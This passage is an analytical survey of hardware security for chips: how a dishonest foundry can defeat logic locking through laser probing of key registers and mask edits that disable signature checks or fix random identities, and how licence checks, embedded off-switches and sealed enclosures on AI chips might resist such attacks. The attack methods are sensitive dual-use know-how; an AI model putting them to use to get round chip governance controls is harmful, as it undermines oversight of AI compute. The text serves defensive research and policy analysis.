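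When the attacker is a foundry, that separation removes much of the guarantee. Shamsi and Jin note that an attacker who can probe even one chosen wire at a time can read the key bit by bit, so an algorithm alone can hardly prevent the attack. Chhotaray and Shrimpton consider a foundry that adds a hidden circuit to a chip and sends the chip to the designer for activation. Once the chip holds the key, the hidden circuit outputs the key. They know of no remotely practical lock that would withstand such a foundry, and a universal circuit would reveal its program in the same way.

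## What a foundry can do with probes and mask edits

The SAT attack recovers EPIC's common key, but Engels and colleagues point out that this does not let a foundry sell extra chips, because each one still needs its own signed chip key.

The correction favours the designer only if the foundry does nothing more than apply inputs and read outputs. Engels and colleagues therefore propose an attacker model in which the foundry can also use its masks and the laboratory where it diagnoses faulty chips.

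Researchers have been slow to adopt this attacker model. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* lists physical exposure of the key among the dangers an evaluation should cover, but in April 2026 Aksoy and colleagues still described two main attacker models, neither of which includes probing or mask edits.

### Three goals for an attacker

Engels and colleagues define three goals and recommend that every paper on a lock or an attack state which ones it addresses:

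1. Unlock surplus chips made from the designer's unaltered masks.
2. Disable or weaken the lock during manufacture, then unlock the chips made that way.
3. Obtain a netlist without the lock.

Unlocking unaltered chips costs the foundry only the extra wafers. Weakening the lock requires a mask edit, a small change to an existing mask that affects every chip printed from it afterwards. The genuine order uses the same masks, so the foundry has reason to finish that order before making the edit. Making surplus chips from an unlocked netlist costs the most because it requires new masks.

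### Why tamper-proof memory does not hide the key

Papers on locking often assume that the key is safe because the chip stores it in tamper-proof memory. Such memory suits encryption hardware, which reads the key only when needed and soon clears it from its registers. But locked logic malfunctions whenever it lacks its key, and Engels and colleagues conclude that every existing scheme keeps the key in flip-flops for as long as the chip is running.

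A constant value is also easier to measure than a rapidly switching one, because an attacker can repeat noisy measurements without controlling the chip's clock or knowing its timing. The foundry has the layout, so it can work out where the key is.

Failure-analysis laboratories can take such readings by exposing wires near the top of the chip with an ion beam and touching them with fine needles. They can also use lasers and electron beams to reach the transistors from the back.

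### An experiment with optical probing

In *The Key is Left under the Mat*, Rahman, Tajik and colleagues used a laser to read locking keys from a working chip. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so the laser reaches the transistors through the back of the chip, and the reflected light varies with their voltage. When the researchers restarted the chip repeatedly, a register that held a 1 switched each time and appeared as a bright spot, while one that held a 0 showed no activity.

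Researchers recovered the keys of both locked circuits they tested on a commercial 28-nanometre FPGA. One was a small circuit with an 8-bit key, and the other was the c1355 benchmark, which has 596 gates and a 32-bit key. The chip's package left the back of the silicon exposed, so they did not have to open the package or thin or polish the silicon.

Rahman and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost someone without the layout less than $20,000, assuming at most eight working days on a microscope rented with an operator for about $300 an hour. A foundry would probably need less time because it already has the layout. A longer key adds little protection because scanning time grows only in proportion to the key's length.

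The test chip was a fairly easy target because an FPGA's logic repeats in a regular grid and the researchers had built the locked circuits themselves. More recent optical attacks have also used FPGAs. *Chypnosis* (2025) describes attacks that read a chip's state while its supply voltage is lowered, and tests them on two 28-nanometre FPGAs. Test circuitry can also help the attacker. In *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), Kiyan, Renkes and colleagues extracted sensitive data by optically probing scan chains.

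### Smaller transistors and blurred readings

*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) argues that optical probing will struggle with newer chips. The smallest distance that a microscope can resolve is

R = 0.61 × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres and an aperture of 3, the result is about 216 nanometres. By comparison, Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on verifying chip supply chains, puts the spacing of transistor gates in a "2-nanometre" process at 45 nanometres. The laser would therefore cover almost five of them side by side, and their signals would blend.

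The same paper suggests that designers pack the key gates tightly among other logic and use heavily doped wafers, which absorb infrared light. But the foundry supplies the wafers and could print some chips on more transparent ones. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* also notes that researchers have optically read the contents of memory in a 14-nanometre chip, although memory cells form a regular array and are easier to tell apart than scattered logic.

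A blurred reading can still help rule out keys. In *A Combined Logical and Physical Attack on Logic Obfuscation*, Zuzak, Liu and colleagues look for inputs for which the transistors under the laser would switch with some keys but not others. They then check whether the reflected light fluctuates, which shows whether the transistors switched, and discard the keys that are inconsistent with the result. A SAT attack searches the remaining keys.

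A method that combines probing with the SAT attack was tested on benchmark circuits locked with four schemes. On average, 21 probes of the chip determined 60.6% of the key bits and partly determined another 10.3%. The SAT attack found the rest in under 30 minutes. The combined attack unlocked each circuit in less than two and a half hours, while a purely logical attack left most of them locked after 100 hours.

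These results weaken the argument that the method is limited by its resolution, but they do not show that it works on a leading-edge processor, which has billions of transistors switching at once. Electron beams are an alternative because the wavelength of light does not limit them, but they usually require more preparation of the chip.

### Turning a random identity into a constant

Most published locks use the same key for every chip, so a foundry can defeat them by probing one unlocked chip. Locks that give each chip its own key rely on random differences between chips, so the foundry needs another kind of attack.

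A mask edit can remove those differences. It disconnects the PUF or random number generator from the lock and ties the lock's input to power or ground, fixing it at 1 or 0. Every chip printed afterwards has the same identity, so a chip key issued for one works in all of them. The foundry does not need to choose a particular value. Engels and colleagues add that the edit can leave the random source untouched, so the chip's self-tests would still pass.

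CLIP appears to be the only scheme in which even the key at the key gates differs from chip to chip, so probing one chip reveals nothing about another chip's key. A foundry can still defeat CLIP by editing the masks so that every chip has the same key.

EPIC's inventors considered mask changes unrealistic, but Engels and colleagues reply that the foundry can alter its existing masks. New masks often contain defects, so repairing them is a normal part of production. Engels and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Lercel and Hector, which found that repair was neither expensive nor slow compared with making the mask. The edit only has to reconnect a few wires, which is much easier than adding new gates.

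### Both attacks on EPIC

In the earlier EPIC example, the chip key 26 worked in only one chip. If a mask edit gave every later chip the same private key as that one, 26 would unlock them all.

The outcome depends on where activation takes place. Engels and colleagues reach these conclusions:

| Foundry's method | Remote activation at the foundry | Activation at the designer's site |
|---|---|---|
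| Probing only | Unlocked netlist | Unlocked netlist |
| Mask edit only | Working surplus chips | No success |
| Both together | Working surplus chips and unlocked netlist | Working surplus chips and unlocked netlist |

With remote activation, the foundry can ask the designer to activate one edited chip, then reuse the reply on copies of that chip. The designer records only one activation, however many copies the foundry makes.

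If the designer activates chips at its own site, the foundry never receives a chip key for an edited chip, so it first has to obtain an unlocked chip and read the common key from it. It can then edit the masks either to wire the common key permanently into the lock or to disable the signature check, so that the chips accept chip keys the foundry has made itself. Disabling the check takes only a small edit because the check ends in a single accept-or-reject signal.

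None of these attacks unlocks surplus chips that the foundry made before the edit. EPIC therefore still protects against a foundry that holds back good chips from the ordinary production run and doesn't edit the masks. An ion beam can rewire individual finished chips, but rewiring thousands would be slow.

Engels and colleagues describe their work as a theoretical evaluation, and they did not probe an EPIC chip or edit a mask. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports the probing part of the argument, and the everyday use of mask repair supports the mask-editing part, but neither demonstrates the combined attack on a commercial chip. Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had reported a malicious hardware modification outside the laboratory. Such changes may be rare, or few people may have looked for them closely enough.

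### Shields and self-erasing memory

A designer can cover a chip with a mesh of fine wires that raises an alarm if someone cuts through it. The mesh protects against needles from the front but not against a laser from the back. Other sensors detect polishing of the back, but *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) notes that optical probing requires no polishing in flip-chip packages, which hold the chip upside down and are commonly used for processors.

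Designers can also place light-scattering structures or noisy components beside the key registers. Zuzak and colleagues avoid these by probing other parts of the logic that depend on the key. A designer would have to obscure every such part, which would be difficult when key gates are spread throughout the circuit.

Some chips erase their secrets when they detect tampering. For example, a chip could count its restarts and delete the key after too many, which would interrupt measurements like those Rahman and colleagues made. They think a foundry could find the counter in the layout and disable it. An outsider without the layout would find this harder, and might lose a chip with each failed attempt.

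The foundry knows where the alarm circuit is, and a mask edit could disable it in the same way as the signature check. Any protection that the foundry manufactures has this weakness. But the foundry needs an unlocked chip to probe, so the edited chips would have to go through activation with the alarm disabled. If the designer activates chips at its own site, the foundry would have to include some edited chips in the genuine delivery, where an inspection might expose them.

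Engels and colleagues regard shields and similar measures as making attacks harder without solving the underlying problem. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* argues instead that locking should protect a design during manufacture, that anti-tamper technology should protect the key afterwards, and that failures of the anti-tamper technology are not flaws in the lock. This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it does not help a designer whose foundry can both build the lock and probe the finished product.

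### Changing how the chip receives its key

Activation at the designer's site is more useful against overproduction than any of these shields, because it forces the foundry to combine two attacks. It also makes edited chips easier to notice if the foundry delivers them as part of the order, because they would all present the same identity and the designer could check each chip's identity against those already on its register.

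This arrangement works best for products that never reach the open market, such as secret military chips, an example given by Engels and colleagues. A third party that steals the layout file but cannot get any chips has nothing to probe. Engels and colleagues add that the original foundry must be trustworthy, since it could make its own chips and might find an insider willing to supply an unlocked one.

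Another possible defence is to make each chip key usable only once. The chip would generate a fresh random number for every activation request, and the designer's reply would work only with that number. An eavesdropper could not reuse an old reply. But a mask edit that turns the random number into a constant would make every request identical, so an old reply would work again. The chip could use a stored counter instead, but surplus chips would all start with the counter at the same value.

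Single-use delivery does not prevent probing either, because under any protocol the common key reaches the locked logic and stays there while the chip runs. *Defense-in-Depth* also lists the key-delivery circuit as a target for optical probing.

Requiring each chip to contact the designer at every start would be stronger in one respect, because surplus chips with the same identity would send suspicious duplicate requests. This works only if the chip cannot run without a new reply and the foundry cannot remove that requirement with another edit.

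### Imaging sample chips

The designer could look for edits in the chips it receives. According to Flashbots, destructive analysis is the most effective method. A laboratory removes the package, strips the chip layer by layer and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. Researchers have used such methods to detect even changes in the doping of individual transistors, which leave the visible wiring unaltered. Unlike an ordinary buyer, the designer can compare the images with its own layout.

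Engels and colleagues are less optimistic. They think a foundry could disguise the altered gate with dummy connections that look exactly like real ones, so the edit would escape even close inspection. Both claims rest on laboratory work, and neither shows how reliably an inspector would find one altered wire among billions. Smaller features make such a wire harder to find. *SoK* (2026), a survey of hardware reverse engineering, cites a study in which researchers imaged the transistors and lowest connections of a 14-nanometre chip and extracted their design, but that chip is several generations behind today's leading processes.

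The larger problem is that destructive analysis covers only samples. Suppose a share f of the delivered chips contains an edit and the laboratory recognises every edited chip it examines. If it examines n randomly chosen chips, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the delivered chips are edited, sampling 100 gives the designer a 63% chance of finding one, and sampling 300 gives a 95% chance. But if the foundry edits the masks after completing the genuine order, none of the delivered chips is edited, so the designer won't find one even by examining them all.

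This timing suits an order made in a single batch, which Engels and colleagues say is common for military products. A chip that stays in production for years is a harder target, because the foundry still needs unedited masks to supply the designer. It would have to keep an edited duplicate of at least one mask or risk sending the designer edited chips. The designer could ask to watch the masks being destroyed when production ends, but the foundry would still have the layout file and could pay for new masks.

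Methods that leave the chip intact could in principle check every unit, including suspicious ones bought on the open market. Flashbots describes an infrared technique that looks through the back of the silicon and shows where there are no transistors. It can reveal large additions, such as a hidden circuit that waits for a particular 64-bit value, which needs more than 400 transistors. Infrared light cannot pass through metal, so the technique does not show the wiring above. It would probably not detect the mask edit described by Engels and colleagues, which adds no transistors. X-ray methods can image the wiring, but they are prohibitively expensive and need a machine the size of a building.

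### Mask edits under extreme ultraviolet light

Foundries print the finest layers of leading-edge chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Almost every material absorbs this light, so an EUV mask is a mirror made of many thin layers, with a pattern of absorbing material on top. Engels and colleagues based their argument on older masks. They cited a 2012 statement by Zeiss, a maker of mask-repair tools, that its equipment worked at well below 20 nanometres.

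EUV masks are more complicated, but manufacturers repair them too. The repair tools use an electron beam to trigger a chemical reaction that removes or deposits absorber at a chosen spot. They have corrected defects only 9 nanometres wide. They have also cut and joined lines, as a mask edit requires, by removing unwanted bridges between lines and rebuilding missing pieces of line 500 nanometres long. Patterns on current EUV masks are four times the size of the printed ones, so a 500-nanometre repair corresponds to about 125 nanometres on the chip.

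Defects buried in the mirror are still difficult to repair. They are invisible to an electron microscope, so engineers compensate for them by reshaping the absorber nearby. Yoo, Dawes and colleagues (2026) report in *EUV multilayer defect repair for advanced masks using rigorous aerial image-based modeling* that the conventional method is slow trial and error and seldom works at the first attempt. Their computer model substantially improved the first-attempt success rate, and they tested it on real defects 21 to 23 nanometres in size.

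The next generation of EUV machines, known as High-NA, will demand more precision. Rodriguez, Chegwidden and colleagues (2024) say in *Advanced absorber and compensation repair for EUV reticles* that repairs will need tighter control of edges. In *EUV Reticles at the Inflection Point*, Sayan, Rodriguez and colleagues also expect smaller margins for error. Chen, Weng and colleagues (2024) say in *Repair processes on next generation EUV materials* that new absorber materials create additional problems.

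These difficulties may matter less to an attacker than to a mask maker. A repair has to restore the intended shape closely enough for the chip to meet its specification, whereas a malicious edit only has to create a connection that conducts reliably and does not disturb its neighbours. If the existing masks could not be edited, a foundry with its own mask shop could replace the one or two involved at far less cost than a complete set. Mask edits therefore appear practical at the leading edge, although none of these studies tested a malicious one.

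Mask inspection is a more serious obstacle for someone acting alone. An edited mask no longer matches the designer's layout, so a routine comparison should flag the change as a defect. A foundry's management could tell its inspectors to ignore it, but a single employee would have to deceive the inspectors and obtain wafers, machine time and a way to get the chips out. Engels and colleagues accept that current locks would almost certainly stop a lone employee, though not a determined foundry.

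## Licence checks built into AI chips

An EPIC chip needs the designer's approval only once. After it accepts its chip key, it works for as long as the hardware lasts, whoever owns it. Some proposals for regulating AI would instead give chips licences that expire and that an authority could refuse to renew. Such a licence check is a governance feature, a function built into a chip to enforce or verify rules on its use.

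The authority that signs the licences could be the chip's designer, a government regulator or several governments acting together. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models how stakeholders might jointly govern AI agents, argues that whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority.

A licence check is aimed mostly at the chip's owner, who may have stolen or smuggled it, whereas logic locking is aimed at the foundry. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that chip security has traditionally protected users, but here the users may be the attackers. A foundry that keeps surplus AI chips for itself is also their owner.

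### Why permission has to expire

A chip's owner can block a regulator's stop command because the owner controls what information reaches the chip, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to disable a chip remotely, since the licence still runs out if the owner cuts the chip off from the outside world.

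This approach is called offline licensing because the licence can be carried to the chip by hand, so the chip does not need an internet connection. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into a licence that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance is used up. The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy or clock cycles. Intel already sells a related product, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions.

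A licence check can slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its computing performance. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated finer control on a model of Nvidia's A100 chip. Restricting one part of the memory system cut the speed of typical language-model calculations by up to 80%, and the controls needed fewer than about 10,000 extra flip-flops. The researchers assume that no attacker can alter the chip's hardware, which excludes a dishonest foundry.

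### A licence check in firmware

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) tried to design the simplest possible licence check. It runs in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, so a manufacturer could add it to chips already sold. The regulator signs each licence, which contains the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

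1. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence with its own ID and a number higher than any it has used before.
2. It checks the regulator's signature with a public key stored in the firmware.
3. It records the licence number, so that the owner cannot use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

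The record of used licences has to be in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits for this, which limits how many licences it can use in its lifetime. Owners could stockpile licences to keep their chips running after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before it issues more.

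The scheme also needs a chip that refuses altered or outdated firmware. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 had the necessary features, and estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. Petrie would leave licensing decisions to a regulator because a chipmaker has conflicts of interest, such as wanting to avoid bad publicity from refusing customers.

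Firmware offers limited protection against someone who attacks the hardware itself. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes more generally that companies do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

### Thousands of separate checks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block performs a simple task that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or choosing which way to send a packet of data. It does so only while it has permission:

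1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block uses electrical noise to generate a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The signature is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with the authority's public key, which is part of its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
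5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its essential logic and the chip's results become faulty.

An old licence stops working when the block's nonce changes, as the small RSA numbers from the EPIC example show. In that example, the signer raises a number to the 27th power mod 55, and the chip checks the result by cubing it mod 55. A block with the nonce 31 needs the licence 26, because 26³ mod 55 = 31. If its next nonce is 8, the licence 26 fails and the block needs 2, because 2³ = 8. Petrie's design uses ECDSA, another standard signature method, instead of RSA.

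An owner could reuse a licence only if a block happened to repeat a nonce that the authority had already signed. Suppose there are a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years. The authority will have signed about 3.65 × 10¹³ nonces, and the chance that a new one matches any of them is

3.65 × 10¹³ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵.

### What the blocks would cost

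Nearly all of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites an ECDSA circuit with fewer than 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. On an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the total. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that each block would also need circuits to detect induced errors and to disguise its power use. But blocks three times as large would still add only 1.5%, so chip area is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Petrie expects the blocks to complicate the chip's physical layout, and warns that a flaw in them could stop legitimate users from running their chips.

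Petrie estimates that the blocks on each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which might worry operators who isolate their data centres to prevent leaks. That figure assumes roughly 600 blocks per chip, and a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. In the example of a million chips, the authority would have to produce about 230,000 signatures a second. It would also have to guard the signing key closely, because a thief could use it to license every chip, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would eventually disable them all. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each use.

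### Signature checks and secret keys

A signature check avoids the main weaknesses of logic locking but has others in their place.

| | Logic locking with a common key | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Key on the chip | Secret | Public |
| What the SAT attack can recover | The common key | No secret key, because the chip has none |
| What probing an unlocked chip reveals | The common key | A public key |
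| What the netlist shows | Logic mixed with key gates | The original logic and the check, both readable |
| What the chip does without the protection | Gives wrong outputs unless the attacker knows the key | Works normally |
| How long permission lasts | Indefinitely | Until the allowance runs out |

An attacker could write the signature check as a formula and use a SAT solver to search for a valid licence, but succeeding would require breaking ECDSA. Outputs from a licensed chip would not help, because every nonce needs a new signature.

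The result of the check is the easier target. A signature check ends in a decision to accept or reject, so someone who can change the circuit has no unknown bits to find. By contrast, when Aksoy and colleagues removed AES from a cipher-based lock, they still had to find 128 unknown bits. A signature check also hides nothing about the design, so it offers no protection against design theft.

Petrie proposes adding some blocks that work differently, in case someone finds a flaw in ECDSA or builds a quantum computer able to break it. One type uses AES with a secret 256-bit key. Another uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce specifies 50 of them that the licence must contain. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits. About 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request would then still be unknown, and trying all 2²⁵ combinations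 at one a second would take about a year. Some requests would contain fewer unknown bits, so the real safety margin is smaller.

These alternatives put secrets back on the chip, where a laboratory could try to read them. If every block has its own secret, reading one does not unlock the rest. But someone has to load the secrets into each chip, and Petrie proposes doing this in a trusted facility.

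### Changing finished chips or changing the masks

Petrie's central argument is that large numbers favour the defender. An attacker normally needs to find only one flaw, but here must defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. The aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. If each of 10,000 chips has 10,000 blocks, altering every block would take 100 million edits, or about 190 years for one machine making one edit a minute. Petrie adds that the features of leading-edge chips are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. Ansari agrees that individually editing thousands of chips is implausible even for a state.

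This argument holds for finished chips but is much weaker for masks, because a change to the masks affects every chip printed from them. If B is the number of blocks, E the cost of one edit, M the cost of changing the masks and N the number of chips, the cost per chip is

B × E for finished chips, and M / N for masks.

If new masks and the engineering work cost $10 million, they add $1,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 10,000, or $100 in a run of 100,000. Both amounts are small for AI chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

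The number of blocks makes a foundry's task harder. Repairing an existing mask in 10,000 places, at an hour each, would take more than a year, whereas defeating EPIC requires editing only a few wires. But the foundry could buy new masks instead, and their price depends little on how many changes they contain. Petrie suggests using several block designs and physical layouts to make the blocks harder to find. This would add to the foundry's engineering cost, but the foundry would pay it only once.

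Ansari therefore considers a state inserting a backdoor at the foundry a more serious threat than a state attacking individual chips. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also warns that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can bypass all its other security mechanisms.

If the foundry does not alter the masks, its surplus chips contain every block and need licences like any other chip. The main design does not tie a nonce to a particular chip, so a licensed customer could request licences for a surplus chip. The authority can still limit the total amount of work it licenses, even if it cannot tell which chips do the work.

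### Audits and sample chips

To address a compromised supply chain, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of the manufactured chips. The proposal does not include a sample size or detection rate.

Having many blocks should make tampering easier to detect, because running a chip without licences would require altering most of them rather than a single wire among billions. If each change is recognisable, half the blocks are altered and an inspector examines ten at random, the chance of missing every change is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. This advantage disappears if the blocks depend on a shared component that a single change could disable.

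Sampling does not detect a foundry that changes its masks after completing the genuine order. Auditing the design has a similar limit, since it shows only what the foundry was asked to make. Both checks work best against a foundry that supplies altered chips to its customers.

A regulator may be able to do more than a customer, such as supervise the foundry or examine suspicious chips found in use. Petrie and colleagues expect that an international agreement would require inspectors to monitor all the relevant chip factories and register all powerful AI chips. Those measures could detect surplus production directly, but they require access that a foundry or its government might refuse.

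The main attacker in the off-switch paper is a secret project with a billion dollars and no state backing. Petrie treats a state attacker, which might help design or make the chips, as a more ambitious case. The blocks are well suited to defending against the secret project, which has to buy or steal finished chips.

### Guarantee processors and sealed enclosures

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, concentrate the protection in one place. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes their two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The processor monitors how the AI chip is used and checks that use against rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model. The enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor, and either shows signs of tampering or responds to it by permanently disabling the chip.

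Firmware updates can change the rules after the chip is sold. The processor accepts an update only if enough of the designated parties have signed it, for example three of five governments. To stop owners from ignoring updates, each licence can state the oldest firmware version it allows. An owner who does not update then loses permission when the current licence expires.

The protection needed depends on the attacker. A company evading domestic rules, or a state cheating on a treaty, wants to avoid being caught, so an enclosure that shows tampering may be enough. A state that openly abandons a treaty does not care about evidence, so the enclosure has to disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne also consider states that help design or manufacture the system and plant subtle weaknesses in it, which they think may be very hard to rule out.

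Ansari considers one enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, though it creates a single point of failure. The enclosure is also less useful against overproduction. It is added after the foundry has made the chip, so a foundry could keep surplus chips and never enclose them. Preventing this would require a chip that does not work without its guarantee processor.

Petrie and Aarne point out that building the processor into the AI chip would put both on the same mask, making it harder to divert chips before the processor is added. This would stop a thief further down the supply chain, but not necessarily the foundry, which controls the mask. They also suggest publishing the processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is to buy three processors from different manufacturers and use a majority vote, so that one dishonest manufacturer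 cannot change the result. The AI chip would still come from a single foundry, and the vote would matter only if the chip acts on the result.

### How close these designs are to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated both embedded off-switches and flexHEGs as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building flexHEG hardware into all leading AI chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work.

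*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, a small part of the full design. The forum post's author says no flexHEG projects were active at the time of writing, and thinks progress has stalled because hardware security is expensive and earns little revenue.

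### Combining licences with logic locking

None of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's survey is a logic lock, and Petrie's off-switch design does not use one either. The part of Petrie's design closest to a logic lock is the block that shares secret bits with the authority. That block could use a physical unclonable function (PUF) as the source of those bits.

The two methods could in principle make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose the designer replaced an essential control block with a universal circuit, and the authority supplied the circuit's encrypted program with the first licence. A foundry that removed the licence check would still lack the program, and would have to obtain it from a licensed chip or write a replacement before its surplus chips could work.

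But every chip would contain the same program, so a foundry that extracted it once could build it into all later copies, which would never need another licence. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the program useless after a certain time or on other chips, but the same foundry would make any circuit that enforced such a limit.

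## Which ungoverned AI chips a lock could stop

An ungoverned AI chip is one whose governance features are missing, disabled or controlled by someone other than the intended authority. Such chips can come about in four ways, and a lock can help with only two, because in the other two nobody who wants the chip governed holds the key.

| Type of chip | How it comes about | Who holds the key | Could a lock stop it? |
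|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus copy | A foundry prints extra copies of a governed chip from unaltered masks | An honest designer | Yes, if activation takes place away from the foundry |
| Altered copy | A foundry changes the masks to disable the governance feature | An honest designer | Not if the foundry is determined, though a lock adds cost and delay |
| Disguised order | A customer orders its own chip and hides who will use it | The dishonest customer | No |
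| Independent chip | The designer and the foundry both work outside the rules | Someone the rules do not bind | No |

### Surplus copies

How much a lock adds depends on the governance feature. A licence check that halts unlicensed chips already covers surplus copies, because they need licences too. A location check only lets someone verify where a chip is, and the chip runs whether or not anyone does so. A surplus copy would therefore work normally, and no regulator would query it because it would not be on any register. An activation lock prevents this by keeping each chip unusable until the designer has recorded it.

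A lock can stop overproduction only if chips are activated away from the foundry and a wrong key makes a chip unusable. SARLock and similar locks don't meet the second condition. If both conditions hold, giving each chip its own key should stop a foundry that makes extra wafers without altering the masks.

### Altered copies

A foundry that edits its masks to disable a governance feature can edit the lock at the same time. The designer could make this harder by having the governance feature supply part of the key, so a chip without the feature stays locked. The foundry would then have to probe an unlocked chip for the complete key and build it into the new masks.

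That work delays the first altered chips, which matters because AI chips lose value as newer ones appear. But the foundry has to do the work only once per design. A lock therefore protects well against a thief without a laboratory and poorly against a foundry that expects to make many thousands of chips.

### When new masks pay for themselves

Suppose that new masks and the engineering behind them cost M dollars, and that each altered chip earns a profit of m dollars. The foundry recovers its costs after

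M / m chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's mask price dates from 2013, and a leading-edge mask set now costs far more. Foundries keep their prices confidential, so the table includes three possible totals for masks and engineering. AI accelerators, the chips that data centres use to train and run AI models, sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. The higher assumed profit applies if the seller gets close to the ordinary price, and the lower one applies if the seller gives a steep discount.

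| Masks and engineering | Chips needed at $5,000 profit each | Chips needed at $20,000 profit each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2,000 | 500 |
| $30 million | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| $100 million | 20,000 | 5,000 |

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A foundry that spent $30 million and earned $20,000 per chip would break even at 1,500 chips, about a third of one percent of that number.

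The risk of being caught changes the result much more than the price of masks does. If the foundry expects to pay a penalty F with probability q, it breaks even on average at

(M + qF) / m chips.

With M at $30 million, a penalty of $1 billion, a 10% chance of detection and a profit of $20,000, that is 6,500 chips instead of 1,500. Each further 10 percentage points in the chance of detection adds 5,000 chips. A lock that added $10 million to the foundry's engineering costs would add only 500 chips.

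The formula leaves out lost customers. But neither fines nor lost customers would deter a foundry acting on its government's orders, since that government could cover the losses and might not care about profit.

### What an extra accelerator needs

Silicon is only part of an accelerator. A foundry would need about 260 standard 300-millimetre wafers to make the chips for 10,000 extra accelerators, if each chip were 800 square millimetres, about the size of Nvidia's H100. Roughly 64 chips of that size fit on a wafer, and about 38 are usable if 60% of them work.

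A plant that starts 50,000 wafers a month starts 260 in under four hours. An extra 260 would delay paying customers when the plant is full, but they are only about 0.5% of one month's output and could pass as scrap or test wafers. Even 450,000 extra chips would take only about 1% of the plant's capacity if the foundry spread them over two years.

High-bandwidth memory is harder to hide. Its stacks of memory chips sit beside the processor and feed it data. At six stacks per accelerator, 10,000 accelerators need 60,000 stacks. Only a few companies make this memory, and the United States already restricts its export. A foundry that makes only processors would have to explain such an order to its supplier, but Samsung makes both processors and memory and also packages chips, so it could supply itself.

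The processor next needs advanced packaging, in which a plant joins it to the memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. This takes specialised equipment, but some foundries own it. The finished packages need circuit boards, power supplies, cooling and, for large AI systems, fast network links. Ordinary suppliers can provide most of these, and a buyer who already runs a data centre may have them.

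Firmware and drivers are a weaker barrier. A chip may accept only firmware that its designer has signed, but if the same signed file works on every chip, a copy from a genuine accelerator will also run on a surplus one. The designer could stop this by encrypting the firmware separately for each registered chip, but that would be another activation scheme, which a foundry could attack with the same probes and mask edits.

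### Counting wafers, chips and memory

An inspector could estimate the surplus from production records:

surplus = wafers × chips per wafer × yield − chips delivered.

Yield is the weak point, because an error of two percentage points on an order of 10,000 wafers with 64 chips each leaves 12,800 chips unaccounted for. Partly defective chips make the problem worse. A designer can sell some of them as a lower grade, so which chips count as rejects is partly a commercial choice. To close the gap, inspectors would have to account for each chip and watch the rejects being destroyed.

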